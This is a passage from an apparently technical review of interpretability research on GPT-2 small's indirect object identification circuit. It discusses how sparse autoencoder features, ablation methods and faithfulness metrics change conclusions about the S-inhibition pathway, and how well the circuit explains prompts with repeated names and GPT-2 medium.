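The second peculiarity is the over-splitting of position itself. Pos has two values and so needs at most two features, but the SAEs split it into ten or more in these queries. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts with the same name order and nothing else obvious in common. Other random seeds and datasets gave similar features, so chance differences between training runs do not fully explain the splitting. In a simplified simulation with two clusters of points, an SAE with 1,000 randomly chosen features had a lower training loss than an ideal one with a feature for each cluster, which shows that the training objective can favour splitting even when the underlying variable is binary.

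Better training closed much of the gap. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared the original design with gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Exchanging two features was now enough to edit IO and Pos almost as accurately as the supervised vectors did, though the edits replaced more of the activation. Top-k SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features, generally did better still with k set to 3, the number of attributes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) accordingly revised their verdict in the conference version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, calling the newer SAEs competitive with supervised features.

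This is good evidence that an unsupervised method can isolate position well enough to control it, but all the successful SAEs were trained on IOI prompts. For the gated SAEs, the researchers also picked the training settings that gave the most accurate edits, which reintroduces some supervision. The features for IO resembled the supervised vectors, but the features for Pos resembled them much less, probably because the SAEs were still splitting Pos across several features.

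### SAGE and later work

*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison without relying on the 2022 list of heads. It used attribution patching to find the connections where each attribute matters, then fitted dictionaries there by least squares. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the dictionaries scored above 0.95 on both reconstruction tests, and single swaps succeeded on more than 90% of prompts. The prompts were simpler than those of Makelov and colleagues, with ten names instead of 216, which may explain some of the improvement.

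Venhoff and colleagues compared these dictionaries with two published SAEs of the residual stream, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Even 16 edits with either SAE had no significant influence on the model's predictions when the target was the subject or the name order. The larger SAE did somewhat better on IO. Neither SAE had learned to reconstruct individual heads, so they took the features active in the residual stream, kept those pointing in roughly the same direction as a head's output, and refitted their strengths. A failure could therefore come from this conversion or from the SAE. Still, the result agrees with the earlier one for SAEs trained on web text.

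The 2026 work on SAEs and IOI has concentrated on other variables. *From Correlation to Cause* trained an SAE on the residual stream at END in a late layer and found features that respond to particular IO names. Removing one feature lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, but the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts after fifteen were removed. These features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, and the most selective ones tended to have the weakest effects (r = −0.56). On reworded prompts, the features still responded to the same names but affected the answer much less. They represent the name to be copied, which is the result of the pathway rather than the signal that steers it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used published SAEs to examine the model's errors on the task.

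### First name, or name before "and"?

SAEs have contributed most to understanding what the position signal means. Wang and colleagues could not say whether it encoded the order of the names or the distance between S1 and S2, but preferred the second reading. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) proposed a third reading, that the signal encodes whether S1 came before or after the word "and".

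For each attention layer, they trained an SAE on the heads' combined output, using general text. In layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's induction heads, they switched off one feature at a time at S2. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 when switched off. Two of these respond to a repeated word that earlier came before "and", and mattered in BABA prompts. The third responds to a repeated word that earlier came after "and", and mattered in ABBA prompts. Path patching the layer 5 features into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified the same three, so they feed into the pathway.

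The researchers then tested the idea without the SAE by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered prompts. They measured how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero.

| What differs in the altered prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| all names, extra text at the start, extra text between S1 and S2 | 93% |
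| "plus" instead of "and" | 68% |
| "with" instead of "and" | 47% |
| "alongside" instead of "and" | 44% |
| a comma instead of "and" | 35% |
| "besides" instead of "and" | 33% |
| "including" instead of "and" | 29% |

The first row largely rules out distance as the content of the signal, because the extra text changed the distance between S1 and S2 but barely reduced the effect. The text preserved both the order of the names and their places around "and", so this row can't distinguish between the other two readings. In the remaining rows, changing one word without changing the order of the names removed a third to over two thirds of the effect. This would not happen if the signal encoded only the order of the names.

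Kissane and colleagues go further and say that the signal carries only the position relative to "and", but the numbers don't establish this. Between 29% and 68% of the effect remains without the word. Some of that may be an artefact of the scale, since replacing an activation with any natural one is likely to do less damage than setting it to zero. But some of it may be information about order that doesn't depend on "and". The signal may also depend on a broader category of words that includes "and". "Plus", the closest substitute in meaning, preserved the most, and a related feature in layer 3 responds to repeated words that earlier stood next to either "and" or "or". A list such as "Anna, John and Mary" would be a cleaner test, because John is the second name but stands before "and".

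### From layer 5 to name mover 9.9

Kissane and colleagues followed these features along one complete route from attention layer 5, through S-inhibition head 8.6, to the query of name mover 9.9. They multiplied the weight matrices along the route, then split the attention score for the second name into contributions from pairs of features, each pairing a layer 5 feature on the query side with a residual stream feature on the key side. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts. The four query features in these pairs respond to repeated words that came before or after "and", and the two key features respond to names that follow "and".

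The result agrees with the supervised breakdown of the scores, although the SAEs had no labels for name order. In both cases, the scores depend on a match between a position feature in the query and one in the key. The SAE calculation also includes a sender, head 8.6, and one of the two name movers whose queries Makelov and colleagues had not traced back.

The pairs lowered the score for the second name in ABBA prompts, where that name is John, and raised it in BABA prompts, where it is Mary. Kissane and colleagues therefore suggest that S-inhibition heads partly boost IO instead of inhibiting S. This distinction doesn't affect the choice between the names, because raising Mary's score by 1 widens the gap as much as lowering John's by 1. The two effects would differ only in how much attention is left for words such as "store".

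The analysis could not use SAEs further along the pathway. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 1 to 6 with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, left the logit difference roughly unchanged, but doing the same in layer 7 or 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, noticeably reduced it. The researchers suspect that these layers need many name-specific features, which are too rare in ordinary text for an SAE to learn. Because of this drop, the calculation goes through the weights of head 8.6 instead of using SAE features of its output.

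### What the chosen attributes can show

Every IOI prompt that Makelov and colleagues used joins the two names with "and", as does every one in SAGE. In such prompts, IO comes first exactly when S1 follows "and". So the Pos vectors would be identical, and every edit would succeed equally often, whether the model tracked the order of the names or their positions relative to "and". The supervised method confirmed that a two-valued variable steers the name movers, but it could not show that the variable's label was partly wrong.

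The same applies to the name attributes. Makelov and colleagues point out that a model could represent Mary as a large vector for female names plus a small correction. A dictionary for such a model would differ from theirs but allow nearly the same edits. They tried adding gender and found no benefit for their tests, so this alternative is unnecessary but not ruled out. A successful swap shows that an attribute is compatible with the model's computation on the prompts tested. To show that the attribute is the unit the model uses, researchers need prompts on which the rival descriptions predict different results.

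## How ablation and metric choices change the faithfulness score, from 2023 to 2026

In every experiment on the pathway, researchers choose what replaces an activation and how to measure the result. These choices affect which heads appear to matter and how well a circuit seems to reproduce the model. The 2022 circuit scored 87% in the original study, but other tests of the same circuit have produced figures from 22% to well over 100%.

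### Noise or a different name

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda examined the effect of such choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They corrupted the S2 token of 500 IOI prompts in two ways. The first replaced S2 with IO, which produces an ordinary IOI prompt with the opposite answer ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"). The second added strong random noise to S2's embedding. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

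| Corruption of S2 | Measure | S-inhibition heads detected | Negative name movers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| different name | logit difference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| different name | probability of IO | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| different name | KL divergence | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| noise | logit difference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| noise | probability of IO | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| noise | KL divergence | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

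All six settings missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted S1 and IO and left S2 unchanged, five of the six settings detected all three name movers, but none detected any S-inhibition head.

The 2022 account can explain this reversal. Suppose a researcher replaces Mary and the first John with two unrelated names. Restoring a name mover's output brings back Mary, the name it had copied, but restoring an S-inhibition head's output can only direct the name movers to Mary's old position, which now holds another name. The absence of the S-inhibition heads from this search's results is therefore no evidence against them.

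Noise also disrupts the model in ways that a different name does not. On normal prompts, the name movers attended to IO with an average weight of 0.58. After the name change, they kept the same pattern with the roles of the two names swapped, as the new sentence requires. After the noise, they attended almost equally to both names, with weights of 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads. After a name change, this brought the name movers' attention almost back to normal and recovered 104% of the lost logit difference, compared with only 49% after noise.

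They suspect that noise creates activations the model never produced in training, so the name movers receive other corrupted information that the S-inhibition heads cannot correct. The behavior of head 0.10 supports this. This duplicate token head normally helps with the task, but it seemed to hurt performance in the noise experiments, where its usual attention from S2 to S1 largely disappeared.

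### Probability or logit difference

When the prompts were corrupted by changing a name, negative name mover 11.10 went undetected with probability as the metric. The corrupted prompts gave the original IO an average probability of only 0.03, and a probability cannot fall below zero, so restoring a head that works against IO could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a drop of 0.027, and restoring 11.10 produced a drop of 0.022. Corrupting the prompts with noise instead left IO with a probability of 0.13, so restoring a negative head could lower it further.

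The problem was worse when Zhang and Nanda used ABC prompts for the corrupted run. The original IO then had a probability of only about 0.0005, so the probability metric detected neither negative head. The logit difference, which has no lower limit, still detected both.

Overlooking the negative heads matters for the pathway because they can hide part of the S-inhibition heads' effect.

### Six choices in a faithfulness test

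Detecting single heads is only one use of ablation. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the full model. Miller and colleagues break the design of such a test into six choices:

| Choice | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | How finely does the graph divide the model? | heads and MLP layers; separate queries, keys and values; neurons; sparse features |
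| Component | What does the researcher ablate? | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | What replaces the activation? | zero, noise, a mean, or a value from another prompt |
| Token positions | Where does the ablation apply? | all positions, or only those the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Does the patch remove or restore the clean signal? | corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
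| Set | Which part of the model changes? | the circuit, or everything outside it |

A comparison of seven studies found that each differed from all the others in at least one choice of method. Wang and colleagues, for example, mean-ablated nodes at specific positions to evaluate their circuit, while Conmy and colleagues resampled edges at all positions.

Corrupting everything outside the circuit on a clean prompt tests something different from restoring everything inside it on a corrupted prompt, although a good circuit should reproduce the model's answer either way. Restoring a head as a node also sends the clean signal to components outside the circuit, which corrupting all the edges outside the circuit prevents.

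### From nodes to edges

The original 87% faithfulness score did not specifically test the query edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. It came from ablating nodes, which leaves all the connections between the remaining heads in place. Head 8.6 could still affect the query, key and value of head 9.9, although the 2022 account relies only on the query. An account with the same heads at the same positions, but with the S-inhibition heads acting through keys or values, would also score 87%.

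Miller and colleagues repeated the evaluation with edges instead of nodes, ablating every edge except those in the 2022 circuit at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified. This design matches the 2022 hypothesis most closely, but the scores were much higher than for nodes, with a median well over 100%. The unlisted connections between the circuit's heads therefore seem, on balance, to reduce the preference for IO.

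Two other tests of the circuit's connections gave the opposite result. Variengien's path tests recovered 50% and 22% of the logit difference. Shi and colleagues found that the circuit's logit difference exceeded the model's on only 24% of prompts, whereas a median above 100% implies that it did so on most of them. Both tests replaced ablated activations with activations from other prompts instead of averages. Shi and colleagues also ablated all token positions, following Conmy and colleagues.

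Miller and colleagues measured the effect of several such changes on the IOI score:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| edges instead of nodes | much higher |
| resampling instead of a mean | lower (statistically significant for nodes, not for edges) |
| all token positions instead of specified ones | lower |
| BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | higher |
| more ABC prompts in the mean | higher |

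The number of ABC prompts probably affects the score for the same reason that resampling does. An average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which can distort the output of later heads just as a single resampled prompt can. A larger set averages these traces away. Wang and colleagues used only about seven ABC prompts per template, so their score might have been higher with more.

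Name order also affects the scores of circuits found by automated search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching to find separate GPT-2 circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts, each with 5% of the model's edges. The ABBA circuit had a faithfulness of −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit scored −0.25 on ABBA prompts and 0.12 on BABA prompts. All four scores are very low, but both circuits did better on BABA prompts, so changing the mix of prompts can change the score of the same circuit. One possible reason is that different layer 5 features feed the position signal in the two orders, as Kissane and colleagues found, and a circuit might capture one of these routes better than the other.

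### Two ways to average

Even with a fixed ablation, the score depends on how researchers combine the prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 1.5:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

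Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, which in this example gives 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives 187.5%. The circuit's logit difference is off by 1 on both prompts, in opposite directions, so the errors cancel under the first method, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had pointed out. The second method exaggerates the error on the prompt where the full model's logit difference is small.

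Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can come from small errors when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the circuit scores 10,100%, although it is again off by only 1.

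The average size of the error in logits avoids both problems, and in the example it is 1. Shi and colleagues used a similar measure, the squared difference between the circuit and the model on each prompt, averaged over prompts. With this measure, errors on different prompts can't cancel, and the result doesn't become huge when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

### Why a score above 100% counts against a circuit

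A circuit that scores 150% favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, but a circuit is supposed to explain the model, not outperform it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the usual normalisation, in which a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of exactly 1, or 100%, so a score of 150% is as far from perfect as a score of 50%.

Leaving out real parts of the computation can produce a score above 100%. The 2022 circuit, for example, scores 114% without its two negative name movers.

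A circuit that lacks an edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query could still score near 100% if it also lacks an edge that feeds a negative name mover, because the second omission raises the score and could offset the first. A score near 100% is therefore weak evidence for any particular edge.

### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts does not by itself determine the best circuit, because the task also depends partly on the ablation. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so the correct algorithm is known in advance. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4.

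One edge in this model runs from the input to the attention head that calculates the proportion. The head uses this edge only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling from another input leaves this information unchanged and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, so the edge becomes essential. Both results are valid, because resampling tests the circuit with the positions already provided, while zero ablation requires the circuit to supply them.

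Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms on this model and concluded that the algorithms missed some of the correct edges. Their reference circuit was based on zero ablation, but the searches used resample ablation. Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

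In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small must recognise that a name should come next and then choose the right one. Mean ablation with ABC prompts preserves the information needed for the first step, while zero ablation can disrupt that step. Mean ablation therefore suits a study of only the choice between names such as Mary and John. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit must also include the decision to produce a name.

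Not all the variation in the score can be justified this way. The replacement value changes what the circuit has to explain, but the order of averaging and dividing and the number of ABC prompts don't correspond to any claim about the model. Some choices also follow from the hypothesis. The 2022 account specifies particular edges and token positions, and Miller and colleagues say that a test of such an account should ablate edges at those positions.

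### Comparisons with random circuits

A score such as 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how other circuits would score. Shi and colleagues therefore compared the 2022 IOI circuit with 100 random circuits of each size, built by adding random paths from the input to the output. The IOI circuit did well against them but failed the stricter matching test, which required a circuit to outperform the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. It did so on only 24%, though the three other circuits they tested from trained models managed just 3% to 10%.

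The comparisons also depended on the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from prompts with different names, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the IOI circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially when the replacement values come from other prompts.

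The heads outside the circuit may explain this odd result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that with the circuit removed, ablating the remaining heads raises the logit difference by 1.08, so those heads must have been pushing the output towards S. Removing them as well would bring the model closer to neutral, and so closer to its original preference for IO.

Beating random circuits is also weak evidence for a claim about specific edges, because a circuit can do far better than chance without being the only good one. On the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size, but the circuits often had different edges from one another.

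### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson propose a way to choose the replacement value. They distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing adds misleading information or produces a combination of activations that later components cannot handle. Only deletion shows how much the model relied on the ablated component.

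The 2022 formula for the two signals predicts a logit difference of 3.30 when both are intact. Deleting the position signal, so that it favours neither name, would leave 0.99. Replacing it with the signal from a prompt with the opposite name order would give −1.32, a total drop of 4.62. Half of that drop comes from deleting the right signal and half from inserting the wrong one.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with one constant, the same for every prompt, that does the least damage:

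a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D(model ‖ model with the component set to a)

Here D is the KL divergence between the two predictions. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the mean. If the output depended linearly on the activation and D were a squared error, the best constant would be the mean. In a real model, the best constant differs from the mean, partly because attention and other later steps are nonlinear.

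Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer on IOI, using six kinds of replacement value. They compared the resulting component rankings with the ranking from matched prompts, which keep the sentence but swap in different random names. The last column shows the median component's damage from optimal ablation as a share of its damage from each method.

| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's |
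|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.590 | 11% |
| value from a random IOI prompt | 0.828 | 18% |
| mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33% |
| mean over matched prompts | 0.833 | 32% |
| value from the matched prompt | 1 | 89% |
| optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

The measured size of a component's effect depends heavily on the ablation method. For a typical component, replacing the output with a better constant than its mean removes two thirds of the damage that mean ablation causes. The ranking of components by importance changes less between methods, especially when zero ablation is excluded.

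Ablating with matched prompts does little damage partly because those prompts carry information about the original prompt, so Li and Janson call this a partial ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments on weight-sparse models, good scores were much easier to reach with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete. A similar leak of information might explain this.

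The 2022 circuit looks much better under optimal ablation than under other ablation methods. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson could find had a KL divergence only 29% lower than the 2022 circuit's. With the other methods, they found smaller circuits with divergences 84% to 85% lower. They count this in favour of optimal ablation, because a circuit that people found through careful study probably contains the important components. It would be circular to then use optimal ablation to defend the 2022 circuit.

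A better reason to take the result seriously is that the constants used in optimal ablation can't carry information about which name is repeated in a given prompt, or whether it came first. In a set with equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts, no single value can replace the position signal. Optimal ablation can restore the background conditions that the circuit needs, but the circuit still has to supply the information that distinguishes one prompt from another.

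### The same circuits under three replacement values

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the 2022 circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit with three replacement values. They used a scale on which 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's score:

| IOI circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
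| 2022 circuit (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge pruning (256 to 268 edges) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The choice of value changes the ranking as well as the scores. The 2022 circuit is the second closest to 1 with mean ablation but the furthest from it with resampling. Edge pruning moves from last place with mean ablation to first with resampling. This comparison somewhat favours edge pruning and EAP-IG, because Zhang and colleagues selected those circuits for scoring at least 0.85 with resampling on a separate set of prompts. Even so, whether the circuit found by hand looks better than the automatic ones depends largely on which column a researcher reports.

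*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation.

### Circuit size depends on the target

The size researchers report for a circuit depends on how faithful they require it to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 small, each trained further from the original checkpoint on the same billion tokens. One received ordinary training, while the other learned to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings. Both still chose the right name on over 99% of IOI prompts.

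Elimadi ranked each model's 32,491 edges with EAP-IG, kept progressively more of them, and replaced what the others carried with values from prompts in which the names had changed places. The table gives the first number of edges tested that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Faithfulness target | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
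| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at a target of 70%, but at 95% its circuit is eight times as large as the robust model's. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the models could differ even where they tied.

The robust model's advantage at high targets is the more reliable part of this reversal. It appeared in all four robust models that passed the study's checks, and again in a pair of models trained on different text. The ordinary model's advantage at 70% did not recur in that pair, where the robust model needed 512 edges to reach that target and the ordinary model needed 1,000.

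The figures for the ordinary model alone also matter for claims that the IOI circuit is compact. About 3% of the model's edges reproduce 85% of the behaviour, but reaching 95% takes about half of them, or roughly 16,000. The behaviour therefore seems to depend on a small number of influential edges and a very large number of minor ones. The pathway from the S-inhibition heads could be central to the influential group and still leave much of the remaining behaviour unexplained. However, EAP-IG ranks edges by an estimate, so some of the 16,000 may be included only because the method ranked a few important edges too low.

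### Conclusions that survive these choices

Several methods indicate that the S-inhibition heads are important. In the 2022 study, mean-ablating all four almost eliminated the circuit's preference for IO. Zhang and Nanda detected at least two of the four in every setting that corrupted S2. Their one design that missed all four could not have detected them if the 2022 account is right. In a study by He and colleagues, swapping the outputs of three of the heads reversed the model's answer in over 90% of cases.

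The S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' attention is also robust. Researchers measure attention weights directly, so the weights do not depend on how they average logit differences or score a circuit. When Wang and colleagues patched the query connections, attention moved from IO to S1. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, attention moved back to the original answer if they had corrupted the input by changing a name, but not if they had added noise.

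The evidence that position matters more than the name's identity comes from experiments that deliberately insert a misleading signal. Such spoofing is a flaw when measuring what happens without a component, but it is useful for testing what a signal means because the 2022 account predicts which wrong answer the model should give. These experiments also leave the rest of the model running, so they don't require choosing a replacement for everything outside the circuit. The exact ratio of 2.31 to 0.99 could change with other prompts.

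The finding that later heads compensate for ablated name movers also holds across replacement values. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more they matter once the name movers are ablated, and compared the ranking with the published list of backup heads. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance, the ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with zero, mean, resampled and random replacement values. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

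The share of the behaviour that the listed edges explain, the size of the circuit and its rank among rival circuits all change with the choice of ablation and metric. None of the whole-circuit scores measures the separate contribution of the 12 edges that run from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries. A better measure would be the change in logit difference on each prompt when a researcher ablates only those 12 edges and leaves the rest of the circuit as it was. Errors elsewhere in the circuit would affect the runs with and without this ablation, so they would partly cancel. Repeating the comparison with mean values, values from a resampled prompt and an optimal constant would show how much of the change comes from losing the signal and how much from the values that replace it.

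## Whether the pathway explains other prompts and the model's errors

Almost all the evidence so far comes from prompts in which one name repeats and GPT-2 small gives the other a higher probability. An account of how the model does this should also predict how its output changes when the prompt changes, and help explain its errors.

### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues ran the first such test themselves. They inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. As a control, they replaced Mary's name with John's in the inserted sentence, so that S occurred three times and IO once.

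| Extra sentence | Logit difference | Probability of IO | S scores above IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| mentions S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| mentions IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Extra text alone did not lower the logit difference in the control, so the drop comes from repeating IO. If the model simply discarded every repeated name, it would have no answer left and the logit difference would be near zero. The account of the individual heads predicts a smaller drop. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second Mary as well as to S2, so they should pass on two signals that partly cancel. Suppose these heads supply the whole preference for IO, and each signal is proportional to the attention its name receives. A fall from 3.55 to 1.23 would then mean that S2 still gets about two thirds of the attention these heads give to the two repeated names.

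The 2022 account cannot predict that split because it only partly explains why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. The paper also acknowledges that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### How the model still finds the answer

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined this split head by head. They wrote 200 prompts in which IO occurs twice and 200 in which it occurs three times. The table gives the logit difference for the full model, for the 2022 circuit, and for a version of the circuit that they extended:

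| Occurrences of IO | Full model | 2022 circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

They put the model's preference for IO with two occurrences at about 89%. That figure matches the average logit difference converted into a probability, so it is probably not the share of prompts on which the model prefers IO.

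The 2022 circuit does far better than the model on prompts that repeat both names, which should defeat it. Nainani and colleagues trace this to the way researchers test circuits, and call it S2 hacking. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2. At the second Mary, the test replaces the output of these heads with their average output on ABC prompts, where no name repeats. The circuit therefore detects that John repeats but not that Mary does, and the name movers avoid John. The researchers in effect supplied the answer when they chose which positions to keep. Ordinary IOI prompts cannot reveal the problem because only S repeats in them.

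In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between S2 and the second Mary. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to S2, and 8.10 also favours it. The signal against John is therefore stronger than the signal against Mary, which fits a reduced but positive logit difference. Head 7.3 contributes little on ordinary prompts, so 7.9 and 8.10 probably produce most of this imbalance.

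Nainani and colleagues then repeated the 2022 search with path patching. The same three name movers had the largest direct effects on the logits, and the same four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. This is good evidence that the query pathway also operates on prompts other than those Wang and colleagues used to discover it. Patching the early heads at the second Mary had the opposite effect to patching them at S2, as expected if they feed a competing signal into the same S-inhibition heads.

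They built the extended circuit by adding ten edges for each extra occurrence of IO, two for each of the three duplicate token heads and two previous token heads. With one extra occurrence, the circuit grew from 110 edges to 120 and its logit difference was 77% of the model's. With two, it grew to 130 edges and 79%. They report that the new circuits reuse all 26 heads and all the original edges. This complete overlap partly reflects the procedure, which started from the 2022 circuit and only added to it. The overlap is also complete only if positions are ignored. The 2022 study counted a head at each position separately, and by that count the duplicate token heads at the second Mary are new.

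It remains unclear why the model suppresses John more than Mary. Nainani and colleagues point to previous token head 2.2, which attends more to whichever name came first, but they did not intervene on it to test its role. Previous token heads help the induction heads detect a repetition, so this preference should make the model suppress the first name more and do worse when IO comes first, but the model does better in that order. In all these prompts, S2 is also the repeated name closest to END and the subject of the final clause, and the S-inhibition heads could be attending to it because of either property.

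### Separate circuits for the two name orders

Name order matters even when only one name repeats. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answers correctly. Its method, ACC++, starts with one head attending to one token. It splits the head's input into the outputs of earlier components, and splits each output along the directions that the head's query and key matrices read. It then removes the most influential pieces, one at a time, until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats for the heads that wrote them.

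The circuits for GPT-2 small formed two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, with no clear subgroups for the 15 sentence wordings. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead. Much of the difference between the ABBA and BABA circuits in GPT-2 small was in the query of name mover 9.9. The signals entering this query in representative ABBA and BABA circuits had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

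Franco and colleagues interpret this as two distinct mechanisms for finding IO, but a single position signal would give the same result, because the signal reverses when the names swap places.

The descriptions of the signals are separate evidence for two mechanisms. In the BABA circuit, four heads mark IO as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at END. The ABBA circuit relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and 63% of those for GPT-2 small passed a test of whether they fit a signal's strongest examples better than they fit random text. The BABA description agrees with Kissane and colleagues' finding that name mover 9.9 responds to names after "and". The evidence for a different mechanism in ABBA prompts is weaker.

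### Inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports three inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) that act on the queries of later mover heads. The negative mover head, 19.1, attends to S2 and lowers S's logit, so it helps the model, unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small. Because these experiments concern a larger model, they can show whether a similar pathway exists elsewhere and whether it works on a different task, but they cannot confirm what heads 7.3 to 8.10 do in GPT-2 small.

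The second task, Colored Objects, has no repeated names. The prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. After one solved example, GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Many of the mover heads that copy names in IOI also copy colours here. Their queries depend mainly on another group of heads, which pass on what the question asks for. Stopping END from attending to the words of the question through these heads reduced accuracy to 35%, about the level of guessing. The inhibition heads are also active, but they attend to all the colours, so their signal doesn't favour the right one.

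The researchers then forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| negative mover | 78.1% |
| inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| both | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. Because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, the gain in accuracy does not mean the model had learned to solve the task. The mover heads' response is more informative. On prompts the model already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Mover heads in this model thus respond to an inhibition signal about colours much as they do to one about names. Head 12.3 also affects the logits directly, but the researchers judged this effect too small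 to explain the improvement.

### Where a wrong answer can arise

When GPT-2 small fails an IOI prompt, the fault need not lie in the S-inhibition pathway. Two measurements help to locate it, the scores of IO and S and the attention of the name movers:

| Possible fault | IO and S | Name movers' attention |
|---|---|---|
| the S-inhibition signal is weak or points the wrong way | S may score higher | shifts towards S |
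| the name movers copy IO, but other components outweigh them | S may score higher | stays on IO |
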